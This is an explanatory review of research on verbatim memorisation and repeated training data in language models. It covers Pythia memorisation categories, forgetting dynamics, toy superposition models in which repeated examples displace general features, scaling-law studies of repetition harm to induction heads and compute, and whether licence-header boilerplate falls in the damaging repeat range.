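A model may reproduce a passage because it saw the passage many times or because the passage follows an obvious pattern. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, separate these cases. They used a public list of every sequence in the training data that Pythia models can complete exactly, given 32 tokens and asked for the next 32. They then sorted the sequences into three categories:

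| Category | Rule | Share for Pythia-70M | Share for Pythia-12B | An example and its copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recitation | More than five copies in the corpus | 88.1% | 83.7% | List of standard Java methods (18,963) |
| Reconstruction | Text that repeats itself or counts upwards | 7.4% | 2.9% | The numbers from 181 to 202 (2) |
| Recollection | Neither of the above | 4.5% | 13.3% | Passage from a court opinion (5) |

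(The shares for Pythia-12B come from the paper's counts. Its printed percentages for that model differ slightly and don't match the counts.)

The larger model memorised 1.87 million sequences, compared with 411,000 for the smaller one. Recollection grew fastest, but recitation remained the most common type at every size, even though the models were trained on the deduplicated version of The Pile.

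Boilerplate falls mainly under recitation. According to Prashanth and colleagues, the recited prose is largely web-page boilerplate, religious texts, and software licences or other legal language, while the recited code is largely boilerplate from web development. They don't give a count for each type. They also use "boilerplate" for the predictable patterns that models reconstruct, but a licence header doesn't fit their rule for that category because it contains neither a repeating pattern nor an increasing sequence.

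Prashanth and colleagues based the threshold of five copies on perplexity, the exponential of the loss. Low perplexity separates memorised from unmemorised sequences best at six copies and hardly at all among sequences with very many copies. They also tried thresholds of one and ten, which generally predicted memorisation no better.

Prashanth and colleagues conclude that, beyond five copies, further exposure hardly makes memorisation more likely. This seems to contradict *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, which reports that memorisation rises steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies, up to 900. The results may differ because Prashanth and colleagues included perplexity in their regression alongside the number of copies. Extra copies lower a passage's perplexity, so the regression can attribute their effect to perplexity. The logarithmic rise is the better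 guide to how extra copies affect memorisation, although neither study varied the number of copies experimentally.

### Forgetting and relearning

A model can recollect some passages after five copies or fewer, while others need many more. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* that recited passages need more copies because training on the rest of the data keeps erasing them.

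They worked out how much each part of a training step changes the loss on a chosen sequence $x$. Let $\ell(\theta_s; x)$ be that loss at step $s$ and $B_s$ the batch of training sequences. The change over one step is exactly

$$\ell(\theta_{s+1};x) - \ell(\theta_s;x) = \sum_{z\in B_s} I_s^{z}(x) + I_s^{\text{fm}}(x) + I_s^{\text{reg}}(x)$$

The first term adds up the influence of every sequence $z$ in the batch. The second is momentum, which carries earlier gradients forward. The third is weight decay, a routine shrinking of all the weights that discourages large values. Each influence is a product of three quantities:

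$$I_s^{\rho}(x) = -\,\lVert \Phi_s(x)\rVert \,\lVert u_s^{\rho}\rVert \,\cos\big(\Phi_s(x),\,u_s^{\rho}\big)$$

Here $\rho$ is any one of the sources of change. $\Phi_s(x)$ is the gradient of the loss on $x$, averaged along the path of the step, and its length measures how sensitive that loss is to changes in the weights. The vector $u_s^{\rho}$ is the part of the weight update that comes from source $\rho$, and its length measures how far that source moves the weights. The cosine is the alignment, which is positive when the source lowers the loss on $x$, negative when it raises that loss, and zero when it changes the model without affecting that loss.

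Eichin and colleagues applied this to Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, focusing on the one-billion-parameter model. They compared four groups of 32 sequences: recited, recollected, and two control groups that the model had not memorised. Sequences in one control group each had up to five copies in the training data, and those in the other had more. At a series of saved checkpoints, the researchers simulated one training step on a batch of ordinary data with the chosen sequences added. This let them measure how a copy would affect the model at that point without finding its real occurrences in the training data.

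The average loss of the recited sequences separated from that of the controls by step 256, and that of the recollected sequences did so by step 1,000. Both steps fall within the first 1% of training, and their order is consistent with the idea that models learn frequent text first. By step 10,000, the model's top choice was correct for more than 80% of the memorised tokens. Its score on a basic grammar test first levelled off at about the same time, so it was memorising passages while it was still learning grammar.

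The groups differed most clearly in alignment. Self-alignment is the alignment between a sequence's loss and the update that a copy of the same sequence causes:

| Group | Self-alignment | Alignment with other training data |
|---|---|---|
| Recited | 0.3 to 0.4 | Negative from step 256, and increasingly so |
| Recollected | About 0.25 | Around zero for most of training |
| Both control groups | About 0.18 | Around zero for most of training |

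With plain gradient descent and a small step, self-alignment would be close to 1 for every sequence, because each copy would move the weights straight down its own gradient. Pythia's optimiser, AdamW, rescales each weight's update by the size of that weight's recent gradients, which turns the overall update away from that direction. Even so, more of the update goes towards lowering the text's own loss for recited text than for the control groups. The repeat count alone can't explain this, since the control group with more than five copies had the same low self-alignment as the other control group.

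The negative alignment in the last column means that ordinary training data tends to raise the loss on recited passages. Weight decay has a similar effect. Eichin and colleagues infer that training constantly overwrites these memories, mostly in the model's lower layers, and that further copies restore them. The recollected passages appear to be stored in a way that other data mostly doesn't disturb, so a few copies are enough.

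As a check, the researchers tried to predict from a single checkpoint which of the 128 sequences the finished model would have memorised. At step 10,000, predictions from the loss alone were correct for 84.4% of held-out sequences, and adding the measurements from the decomposition raised this to 90.6%. The measurements evidently help predict later recall, but they do not prove that the passages need relearning, because nobody trained a model in which the copies stopped halfway through training.

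The results have some technical limitations. The saved checkpoints lack the optimiser's internal state, so Eichin and colleagues left out momentum and estimated the rescaling from other data. They also could not confirm exact recall for 10% to 20% of the sequences they drew from the public list, probably because of tiny numerical differences between computers, since one different token is enough to fail the test, as with the Apache headers.

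The largest gap in this evidence on licence headers comes from the choice of text. Eichin and colleagues excluded code because it often contained boilerplate, and their filter also rejected text with code symbols or many capital letters, so a header inside comment marks would probably not have passed. The recited passages may include web notices or legal prose, but applying the findings to licence headers is an inference.

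If the result carries over, it affects rare and common boilerplate differently. In a run of 143,000 steps, a passage with ten copies appears about once every 14,000 steps, which gives the model plenty of time to forget it while training on other data. The header in the earlier calculation appears seven times in every step, leaving almost no time for forgetting. Its later copies help the model retain it, but far fewer than a million might be enough. Larger models may need even fewer, since Eichin and colleagues found that the forgetting weakened as model size increased.

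## A small model in which a repeated example displaces a general feature

A memorised passage takes up some of a model's capacity, and a model with little to spare may lose a more general feature as a result. This is hard to observe in a language model because nobody has a complete list of its features. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) studied a network so small that they could draw everything it stored. The network processed lists of numbers instead of text, so applying the results to licence headers is an inference.

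### The network and its data

Elhage and colleagues had demonstrated superposition in this network, which they trained on an unlimited supply of fresh examples. Henighan and colleagues trained it on a fixed dataset of $T$ examples instead.

Each example is a list of 10,000 numbers, one for each feature. A feature is absent (zero) 99.9% of the time and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, so an example has about ten active features. The researchers then rescaled every example to length 1. The network compresses an example $\mathbf{x}$ into a hidden vector $\mathbf{h}$ of two numbers and tries to rebuild the original from it:

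$$\mathbf{h} = W\mathbf{x}, \qquad \mathbf{x}' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}W\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b})$$

The matrix $W$ has two rows and 10,000 columns, and each column is the direction of one feature in the plane. The vector $\mathbf{b}$ holds learned offsets. Training minimises the squared distance between $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{x}'$, averaged over the dataset. Because every example has length 1, a network that always outputs zeros has a loss of exactly 1.

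Two dimensions are far too few for 10,000 features, so the network has to leave out nearly everything. What it keeps depends on the size of the dataset.

### Small datasets: examples stored as a polygon

When the dataset is small, the columns of $W$ are scattered irregularly, but the hidden vectors of the training examples are evenly spaced around a circle. Each example has its own direction. This direction is a data-point feature because it responds to that example alone, whereas a generalising feature responds to a property that examples share.

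This arrangement works because the examples hardly overlap. Two of them have an active feature in common only about 1% of the time. If no two examples overlap at all, the network can store them perfectly. Before the offsets and the ReLU, its output for one example is a mixture of all the stored examples. On a circle of radius $r$, the right example has a weight of $r^2$ in the mixture, its two neighbours have $r^2\cos(2\pi/T)$ each, and the others have less. The offsets can cancel the neighbours' contribution, and the ReLU then removes everything negative. The right example comes out at full strength if

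$$r^2\left(1 - \cos\frac{2\pi}{T}\right) = 1$$

The radius must be 1.2 for five examples, 6.8 for 30, and 225 for 1,000. With unlimited numerical precision, the network could store any number of non-overlapping examples in two dimensions.

To measure how much of the hidden space an example occupies, Henighan and colleagues define its dimensionality:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{h}_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{\mathbf{h}}_i \cdot \mathbf{h}_j)^2}$$

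Here $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the hidden vector of example $i$, $\hat{\mathbf{h}}_i$ is the same vector scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all the training examples, including example $i$ itself. The dimensionality is 1 if no other example's hidden vector has a component in the direction of $\hat{\mathbf{h}}_i$, and it falls as those components grow in magnitude.

If the hidden vectors of five examples lie at the corners of a pentagon with a radius of 1, their components along the direction of the first are 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. The squares of these components add up to 2.5, so the dimensionality is 1/2.5, or 0.4. The five examples share the two dimensions equally, at 2/5 each. Each corner of a polygon with $T$ corners has a dimensionality of $2/T$, and the measured values for small datasets follow this formula. The same measure works for features, with the columns of $W$ in place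 of the hidden vectors.

### Large datasets: five general features

When the dataset is large, the pattern reverses. Five of the 10,000 features form a pentagon, and the network barely represents the other 9,995. Each of the five has a dimensionality noticeably below 0.4, because the other features each add little to the sum in the denominator but together make up a significant part of it. The individual examples have dimensionalities close to zero.

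These five features are general in that they help with new examples, but they help very little. On average, each feature accounts for one ten-thousandth of an example's squared length, so reconstructing all five perfectly would lower the loss only from 1 to 0.9995. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a co-author noted that only the general solution did better than chance on new examples, although commenters disagreed about what should count as memorisation.

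Between about 700 and 5,000 examples, Henighan and colleagues found neither pattern. Examples and features both had low dimensionality, and the drawings were hard to interpret. The loss on new examples rose to about 1.01, slightly worse than that of a network that outputs only zeros, and then fell. This rise and fall is double descent, in which more data first makes a model worse on new examples and then better. It also appeared in networks with more hidden dimensions. Raising the weight decay to 1.0 removed it, and training for longer made it larger.

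Six months later, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023), Jermyn, Olah and Henighan reported that the disorder at intermediate dataset sizes came from poor optimisation, because models with so few dimensions are difficult to optimise. They tried a range of learning rates and found that storing the training data gave the lowest training loss for datasets of up to about 500,000 examples. Above that size, learning general features gave the lowest loss, and the switch was abrupt.

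With more than roughly 1,000 examples, overlaps prevent the network from storing each one exactly. The better-trained networks instead store clusters of examples that share features. These clusters are intermediate between single examples and general features.

### How often a general feature has to occur

Adam Jermyn, then an independent researcher, added two extensions to the original paper. In the first, he investigated what determines the dataset size at which general features appear. Weight decay might set this size by stopping the network from making the circle of stored examples big enough. If so, stronger weight decay should make general features appear with smaller datasets, but it made no difference.

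The other possibility was that the network needs to see each feature several times, in different combinations, to tell it apart from the features around it. Jermyn varied how rare the features were and compared the networks by the expected number of times each feature occurred in the dataset. By this measure, the change came at roughly ten occurrences for all of them. For features present 0.1% of the time, that is 10,000 examples.

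The rule is approximate. The curves agreed less well in networks with more hidden dimensions, and Jermyn thought there might be more to the explanation. The later update also changes what the rule means. At 500,000 examples, each feature occurs about 500 times. This training procedure therefore starts to find general features at ten occurrences, long before those features give the lowest training loss.

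### One example repeated five times

For the second extension, Jermyn put copies of a single example into a dataset of 30,000, which is large enough for the network to learn its usual five features. Two or three copies changed nothing. With five copies, about 0.017% of the dataset, the repeated example occupied one corner of the pentagon. Four general features occupied the other corners, and the fifth disappeared.

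When Jermyn repeated several different examples, each one replaced a general feature. With more than five repeated examples, the network stored five of them and lost all its general features.

A rough calculation explains why so few copies are enough. Let $N$ be the number of features, $q$ the probability that a feature is present, $A$ its typical strength and $R$ the repeat count of the example. A general feature occurs about $Tq$ times in the dataset, so learning it is worth about $ATq$. The repeated example has about $Nq$ active features and occurs $R$ times, so storing it is worth about $ARNq$. Storing the example is worth more when

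$$ARNq > ATq, \qquad\text{or}\qquad R > \frac{T}{N}$$

In Jermyn's experiment, a general feature occurs about 30 times. Three copies of an example with ten active features also contain 30 feature values, so the repeated example and the general feature are equally valuable to learn. Five copies contain 50, which makes the example more valuable. The number of copies needed to match a general feature does not depend on how rare the features are, because rarity reduces both counts in the same proportion.

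Jermyn tested this rule on many networks, each with one repeated example. He checked whether that example was among the top 0.1% by dimensionality, as a rough sign of memorisation. When the dataset was large relative to the number of features, the boundary was close to $R = 0.4\,T/N$. For smaller datasets, the network needed more than $T/N$ copies to memorise the example. The results were noisy, and some networks near the boundary stored the example for a while and then lost it.

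Dividing the rule by $T$ gives the threshold as a share of the dataset. At the fitted boundary, the copies have to make up more than $0.4/N$ of all examples. If this carried over to text, a passage with a fixed number of copies would eventually fall below the threshold as the corpus grew. A common licence header gains copies as the corpus grows, so its share stays about the same, and collecting more data would not bring it below the threshold.

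This experiment is the clearest known example of a repeated item displacing a general feature in a model. The network can represent only five things, the drawing shows which five, and a few extra copies of one example are enough for that example to replace one of them. In a language model, a higher loss on other text could have many causes and would not show which feature was missing.

But the lost feature was worth at most 0.0001 of the loss on new examples, and it was no more important than the 9,995 features that the network already ignored. In real text, some features matter far more than others, and a model would probably lose the least useful first. The dataset also had far fewer than the 500,000 examples at which general features give the lowest training loss, so the repeated example displaced a feature from a solution that training happened to reach. The update does not report the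 same test on better-trained networks.

### Replications and limits

Jermyn also replicated the original results and found the same pattern, but his middle range ran from about 100 to 20,000 examples instead of 700 to 5,000. Neither he nor Henighan and colleagues could explain the difference. Hobbhahn's *More Findings on Memorization and Double Descent* (2023) describes a replication with 1,000 features, each present 1% of the time. The transition came at datasets one tenth the size, as the rule of ten occurrences predicts.

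Hobbhahn found the same transition in a network with separate weights for compression and reconstruction and a ReLU between them, so the effect of dataset size doesn't depend on using one matrix for both jobs. The transition also appeared with cross-entropy loss, which language models use. These replications varied the size of the dataset but not the number of copies of an example.

The small model has only two dimensions, so space is much scarcer than in a language model. Even Pythia-70M has 512 dimensions, and Bereska and colleagues estimate that it has thousands of effective features in one layer, so a single stored header would take up very little of the space. Many repeated strings would have to compete with general features at once for the loss to be noticeable.

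The small network also trains on the whole dataset at every one of its 50,000 updates, so it processes even an unrepeated example 50,000 times. A language model trains on most passages once or a few times, with much other text in between. Eichin and colleagues found that this other text tends to overwrite recited passages. The small network trains on every copy of the repeated example at every step, so there is no gap in which it could forget the example.

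Chris Olah, another author of the original paper, took a first step towards real data with a network that recognises handwritten digits. Real examples usually activate several features, so he looked for the direction $\mathbf{v}$ that best singles out each one:

$$D_i^{*} = \max_{\mathbf{v}} \frac{(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h}_i)^2}{\sum_j (\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h}_j)^2}$$

A few images, mostly oddly drawn digits, scored almost a hundred times higher than typical ones. Olah thought the network might have memorised them. Hobbhahn reproduced the result in *More Findings on Maximal Data Dimension*, but the curve of scores looked much the same before training, when the network could not have memorised anything, so a high score may only mean that an image is unusual.

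### Later tests in language models

Among text models, language diffusion models, which learn to restore corrupted text, show the closest match to the effect of dataset size. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) reports that a model with about 24 million parameters restored its training examples perfectly when the dataset was small, but failed on unseen text. With more data, it restored fewer training examples and more unseen ones. These results measure the model's output, so they do not show whether it stored the training examples as data-point features.

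Researchers who look for such features directly have to make sure that their tools do not create them. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, tested a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts a layer's output from its input. The transcoder had to imitate a function that takes the absolute value of each number in a list. One particular list, with ones in the first three places and zeros elsewhere, made up 5% of the data. The function treats every number separately, so it has no special mechanism for that list, but the transcoder learned a latent for it. This reduced the sparsity penalty because one latent could be active on that list instead of three.

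More repetition or a stronger penalty made such latents more likely. Olah removed the false latent by also training the transcoder to match how the function's output responds to small changes in its input. The penalty in a sparse autoencoder could produce a latent for a licence header in the same way.

In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained small language models on 20,000 children's stories that appeared once and 100 that appeared 128 times. In a second version, they attached strings of random tokens to the 100 repeated stories. They then tried to remove the memorised text by switching off the neurons that seemed responsible for it. If each repeated item had a direction of its own, as in the small network, removing it should hardly affect other text. Removing the random strings came closer to this result. Removing the stories harmed the model's predictions of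 new stories more, which suggests that it had memorised them partly with neurons it also uses for language in general. A licence header is also made of ordinary words and grammar, so it may behave more like a story than a random string, but Ghosal and colleagues did not test one.

A passage of text also spans many tokens, whereas the small network stores each example as a single point. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, found that the parts of a model that start a memorised passage can also continue it, while others can only continue it. One passage may therefore depend on several features.

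Memorisation doesn't always displace a general skill. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer model on 40,000 addition problems, roughly 2,000 of which had wrong answers. The model learned the wrong answers and still solved new problems almost perfectly. On the problems with wrong answers, the first digit of the correct sum was often detectable in a middle layer before the model produced the memorised answer. These answers were errors, not repeated text, but the result suggests that a model with enough capacity can keep a general skill and build exceptions on top of it. None of these language-model experiments checked whether repeating a passage had made a general feature disappear.

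## What repeated data costs the whole model

Researchers can't list the general features a language model has lost, the way Jermyn could for the two-dimensional toy model, but they can measure how well the model predicts text it has never seen. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) did this in a controlled study, *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*. They trained models of many sizes on 100 billion tokens each. In the main experiment, each model saw 90% of its tokens once, and the other 10% came from a small random sample of ordinary text repeated many times.

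### Damage peaks at a middle repeat count

The repeated 10% can consist, for example, of 1% of the training tokens seen 10 times, 0.1% seen 100 times or 0.01% seen 1,000 times. For a model with 800 million parameters, the worst choice was roughly 0.1% seen 100 times. The model's loss on new text rose almost to that of a model with 340 million parameters and no repeats, so the repetition did about as much harm as removing at least half its parameters. Leaving out the repeated 10% would have done much less harm.

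Hernandez and colleagues use rough arithmetic to show why training might lead to this result. A model with 800 million parameters typically has a loss of about 2.0 nats per token, and one with 400 million has about 2.2. Suppose the larger model memorises the repeated 10% perfectly but becomes as bad as the smaller one on everything else. Its average training loss is then 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98 nats, slightly better than 2.0. Training lowers the average loss, so it favours memorising the repeated text even though the model gets worse at predicting new text.

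The exchange is only possible in a middle range, where the repeated sample is small enough to memorise but large enough to take up much of the model's capacity. The model can't memorise a large sample that repeats a few times, and it needs little capacity to memorise a tiny sample that repeats thousands of times. This is a hypothesis, since the researchers did not measure how much capacity the repeated text occupied, but it fits their observation that the damage peaked when the loss on the repeated text approached zero.

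The damaging range moves to lower repeat counts as models grow. For a model with $N$ parameters, the damage was at least half its maximum between roughly these two repeat counts:

$$R_{\text{low}} = 4.2\times10^{6}\,N^{-0.56}, \qquad R_{\text{high}} = 5.1\times10^{7}\,N^{-0.50}$$

For a model with 800 million parameters, the range is about 43 to 1,800 repeats. The individual measurements were noisy, and a clear trend appeared only after the researchers averaged runs with different shares of repeated text.

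### Copying and induction heads

Repetition harmed models' ability to copy from earlier in the same text far more than it harmed overall prediction. Language models do this copying partly with induction heads. These are a type of attention head, a component that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head relies on another attention head that records at each position which token came just before. The induction head then finds an earlier position whose preceding token matches the current token, and makes the token at that position more likely to come next. If "Potters" has already appeared as "Pot" and "ters", an induction head can predict "ters" the next time "Pot" comes up. The mechanism works on any text, even random tokens, so it is a good example of a general ability that a model can lose.

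Hernandez and colleagues tested copying by measuring models' loss on the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book pasted 11 times in a row. Repeats made up only 3% of the models' training tokens, at the most harmful repeat count. On ordinary new text, these models did as well as models trained without repeats that were at most 1.15 times smaller. On the copying test, several did only as well as models three times smaller. Another test used random sequences to measure how strongly attention heads attend to the matching earlier position. The average reduction on that test was equivalent to using a model 1.47 times smaller.

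The researchers compared the loss on individual words in two one-layer models, one trained with 10% repeated data and one without repeats. At the last three appearances of "Potters" in the paragraph, the model trained without repeats gave "ters" a probability above 97% after "Pot", while the model trained with them gave it less than 4%. Among two-layer models, which can contain simple induction heads, the one trained with repeats failed similarly on the invented word "unDursleyish", giving "ley" a probability of 0.4%, compared with 68% for the one trained without them.

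This result is closer to the toy model's than those of the other language-model experiments are, because the damage is to a known general mechanism. In one two-layer model, a head that relies on fixed word associations seemed to have replaced the induction head entirely. But when the researchers traced which heads contributed to each prediction, they could not clearly tell whether the induction head had weakened or other heads were interfering with it. The extra damage to the matching step appeared only when repeats made up a small share of the data.

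Some of the harm lasted after the model had forgotten most of the repeated text. In an extreme case, the researchers trained the model on data that was 90% repeats, then on Python code. It soon lost most of what it had memorised, but it predicted Python only as well as a model 1.6 times smaller trained on Python from the start.

### The cost in compute

Hernandez and colleagues trained every model on 100 billion tokens, whatever its size. Developers now usually choose model size and data together, often starting from the "Chinchilla" rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with the amount of data scaled to model size. They trained models of six sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, on a deduplicated set of educational web pages. The number of training tokens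 $T$ ranged from a quarter to four times the Chinchilla amount, except for the largest model, which they trained only on the Chinchilla amount.

Repeats again made up 10% of the tokens. If each repeated document occurs $R$ times, the pool of distinct repeated text contains

$$D_r = \frac{0.1\,T}{R}$$

tokens. Raising $R$ therefore shrinks the pool without changing the total amount of repetition. The researchers tried values of $R$ up to 20,000, shuffled the copies among the other documents and tested every model on the same unseen pages.

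The loss again peaked at a middle repeat count. At the worst setting for each model and training length, it was between 1.0% and 4.2% higher than without repeats. The location of the peak followed

$$R_{\text{peak}} = 2.31\times10^{10}\,N^{-0.96}$$

and hardly depended on how long the model trained. For 800 million parameters, slightly beyond the range of these experiments, the formula gives about 65 repeats. That is near the 100 that Hernandez and colleagues found, despite the different data and training lengths.

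A loss increase of a few per cent sounds minor. To express it in more practical terms, Chudnovsky and colleagues asked how much compute a model without repeats would need to reach the same loss. The compute-equivalent loss is the share of the actual compute that this model would save:

| Parameters | Worst repeat count according to the formula | Compute-equivalent loss at the worst setting |
|---|---|---|
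| 34 million | 1,360 | 0.19 |
| 48 million | 980 | 0.19 |
| 63 million | 750 | 0.21 |
| 93 million | 520 | 0.21 |
| 153 million | 320 | 0.26 |
| 344 million | 150 | 0.33 |

(The losses are for models trained on the Chinchilla number of tokens.)

At the largest size, the repeats wasted a third of the compute, although only a tenth of it went on repeated text. The reason so small a rise in loss is so expensive lies in the curve that relates loss to compute $C$, measured in arithmetic operations. The researchers fitted it to their six models without repeats:

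$$L(C) = 2.365 + 6.647\times10^{5}\,C^{-0.317}$$

The first term is a floor of 2.365 nats that more compute cannot lower, because text is never fully predictable. According to the curve, the largest model without repeats has a loss of 2.929 nats, which is 0.564 above the floor. If repetition raises the loss to 3.005 nats, that is a 2.6% increase in the total but a 13.5% increase in the part above the floor, which becomes 0.640. That part shrinks slowly as compute grows, so reducing it by a factor of 1.135 takes $1.135^{1/0.317}$, or about 1.5, times as much compute. A model without repeats could therefore have reached 3.005 nats with about two-thirds of the compute.

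The one-third figure is less certain than the existence of the peak. The curve has three adjustable numbers and is fitted to only six models, which it matches to within about 0.015 nats. An error of that size at the largest model would change the compute-equivalent loss by around 0.05. The researchers also ran each setting only once, so they could not measure random variation between runs.

### Why a peak can appear without a neural network

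Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduced the peak in linear regression, which has no attention heads or layers. In their example, a number depends on many features, but the model has access to only $m$ of them, so the contribution of the rest acts as noise. This noise varies between different examples and largely averages out, but it is identical across $r$ copies of the same example, so the model fits it as if it were a pattern. The variance of the summed noise grows with $r$ for separate examples but with $r^2$ for copies.

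The paper gives an exact formula for the resulting error on new examples:

$$\frac{\text{error}}{\lVert\beta_{\text{out}}\rVert^2} = 1 + \mathrm{tr}\Big[(C_u + rC_d)^{-1}(C_u + r^2C_d)(C_u + rC_d)^{-1}\Big]$$

The matrices $C_u$ and $C_d$ summarise the visible features of the unique and repeated examples, and $\lVert\beta_{\text{out}}\rVert^2$ is the variance of the hidden contribution. The 1 is the error the learner can't avoid, and the trace is the extra error from a limited and partly repeated dataset.

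A simplified case shows where the peak comes from. Let there be $n$ unique examples, spread evenly in all directions, and $d$ repeated examples at right angles to each other. The extra error is then

$$\frac{m-d}{n} + d\,\frac{n + r^2m}{(n+rm)^2}$$

With 100 visible features, 900 unique examples and 100 places for repeats, it comes to:

| Copies of each repeated example | Repeated examples | Extra error |
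|---|---|---|
| 1 (no repetition) | 100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.109 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.124 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.130 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.130 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.123 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.118 |

Each repeated example can distort the learner's fit in only one direction out of 100. More copies make that distortion worse until the learner fits the example almost exactly, and then it levels off. As the number of copies rises, the number of distorted directions falls. Removing all 100 repeated rows would give an extra error of 0.111, so from five copies upwards, the repeats in this table are worse than leaving those rows out.

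In the researchers' regression simulations, a learner with access to more features peaked at a larger pool of repeated examples, just as larger language models did. The regression shows that duplication alone can produce such a peak. It doesn't show that duplication harms language models for the same reason, and it contains nothing like an induction head.

### Repeating the whole corpus

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, seem to contradict these results. They trained more than 400 models, the largest with 8.7 billion parameters, and repeated the entire training set instead of a small part of it. They trained one of the largest models on 178 billion different tokens and another of the same size on four passes over 44 billion tokens. The second model's final loss was only 0.5% higher.

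The researchers summarised their results as an amount of effective data. If a corpus has $U$ distinct tokens and the model repeats it $E$ times after the first pass, the training is worth

$$D' = U + 15\,U\big(1 - e^{-E/15}\big)$$

fresh tokens. Four passes are worth about 3.7 passes over fresh text, and sixteen are worth about 10.5. However many passes the model makes, the total never exceeds 16.

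The results are compatible partly because the repeat counts differ so much. Four repeats also did little damage in the mixed corpora, where the small models reached the peak only after hundreds of repeats. The formula of Chudnovsky and colleagues puts the peak at about seven repeats for 8.7 billion parameters, but this extrapolates to a model 25 times larger than any they trained.

The size of the repeated pool matters as well. The 44 billion tokens amounted to five for every parameter, far too many to memorise in four passes. At the peak for the 344-million-parameter model, the repeated pool held 4.5 million tokens, or one for every 76 parameters. A model can lower its loss on a pool that small by memorising it, but it then learns less from the remaining 90% of its training data. When the pool is too large to memorise, the model can lower that loss only by learning patterns that mostly help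 with new text too.

Repeating a whole corpus does become harmful eventually. In some of the runs by Muennighoff and colleagues, such as those with 44 passes, the loss on new text began to rise partway through training. Their formula cannot describe this, because it allows extra passes to become useless but never harmful. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, corrected this by treating all the tokens as fresh and then adding a penalty to the loss. In its simplest form, the penalty is

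$$P\,E\,\frac{N}{U}$$

where $P$ is a constant fitted to the experiments. Four passes over 44 billion tokens with 8.7 billion parameters give a penalty of about $0.6P$. Sixteen passes over 100 million tokens with 344 million parameters give $52P$, almost 90 times as much. A more detailed version fitted better and showed that each extra pass did more harm than the one before.

Training settings can reduce the harm. Lovelace and colleagues found that increasing weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 lowered $P$ by about 70%. Chudnovsky and colleagues used a weight decay of only 0.01, and Hernandez and colleagues did not study its effect. Stronger weight decay might therefore also reduce the peak in mixed corpora, but none of the three papers tested that.

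A small corpus can also tolerate more repetition when the model trains on fresh text alongside it. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, mixed limited amounts of German, mathematics and other specialised text with unlimited general text in over 2,000 training runs. The best repeat count for the specialised text reached 15 to 20. But they judged each model on new text from the specialised domain, where repetition lowers the loss up to a point and then raises it, while Hernandez and Chudnovsky and their colleagues looked for harm to performance on general text. Someone who repeats German web pages to improve a model's German may accept a small loss elsewhere, but repeating a cookie notice ten thousand times brings no similar gain.

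### Where licence headers fall

These experiments repeated ordinary documents rather than boilerplate, and in the main mixed-corpus experiments the repeated text made up exactly 10% of the tokens, so any conclusion about licence headers is an inference. For future work, Hernandez and colleagues suggested inserting repeated sentences or paragraphs at the start or end of other text, which is much closer to how a header occurs.

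Text repeated about 150 times does the most damage to a model with 344 million parameters. Common licence headers occur thousands of times or more. In The Pile, two of the many layouts of the Apache header occur 4,323 and 5,526 times. If the same curve applies to headers, the common ones may be repeated too often to fall in the most damaging range. The older formulas from Hernandez and colleagues give a wider range for this model size, from about 70 to 2,750 repeats, but both layouts are still above it. For a model as small as Pythia-70M, the upper limit is about 6,100, so both layouts would fall within the range.

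The amount of text involved also suggests that a single header does little harm. The most damaging pool for the 344-million-parameter model held 4.5 million tokens. Matching that would take about 35,000 different 130-token headers, each repeated about 150 times.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, provide some direct evidence that very frequent material can be harmless. They trained models on artificial biographies and measured how many facts the models stored. One-eighth of the training tokens came from useful biographies, each seen 100 times, and the rest were filler. When the filler described 100 million other people, who rarely recurred, the models stored up to 20 times less of the useful information than models trained without filler. When the filler described the same 1,000 people repeatedly, the models stored as much as they did without it. This repeated filler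 varied in wording, so it resembles boilerplate only in how often its content appeared.

Less common boilerplate may damage a model more than the well-known licences do. In the corpus that Wang and colleagues measured, lines with more than 20 copies made up 11.1% of the text, close to the 10% in these experiments. The number of copies varies widely from line to line, and some lines presumably fall in the damaging range, but no published experiment has used such a mixture.

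The range is uncertain for larger models. At 7 billion parameters, the formula of Chudnovsky and colleagues puts the peak at about eight repeats, while the older formulas put it anywhere from 13 to 610. Above roughly 62 billion parameters, the newer formula gives less than one repeat, which is impossible, so it must fail somewhere below that size. If the general trend holds, common headers are even further past the peak in large models, and passages with a few dozen copies become more of a concern.

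### When different wording counts as repetition

A repeat count also depends on what the model treats as a copy. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 web texts and made altered versions of each by dropping words, changing characters or capitals, or translating it into Chinese, French or German. They then compared the gradient from each original with those from its altered versions. If two gradients point in the same direction, training on either text changes the model in much the same way.

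In small models, the gradients mostly followed surface features such as language and capital letters. The gradients for a text and its translation were often no more alike than those for two unrelated English texts. In larger and more capable models, the gradients for a text and its translation were more similar, though not identical. The same corpus may therefore contain more effective repetition for a large model than for a small one.

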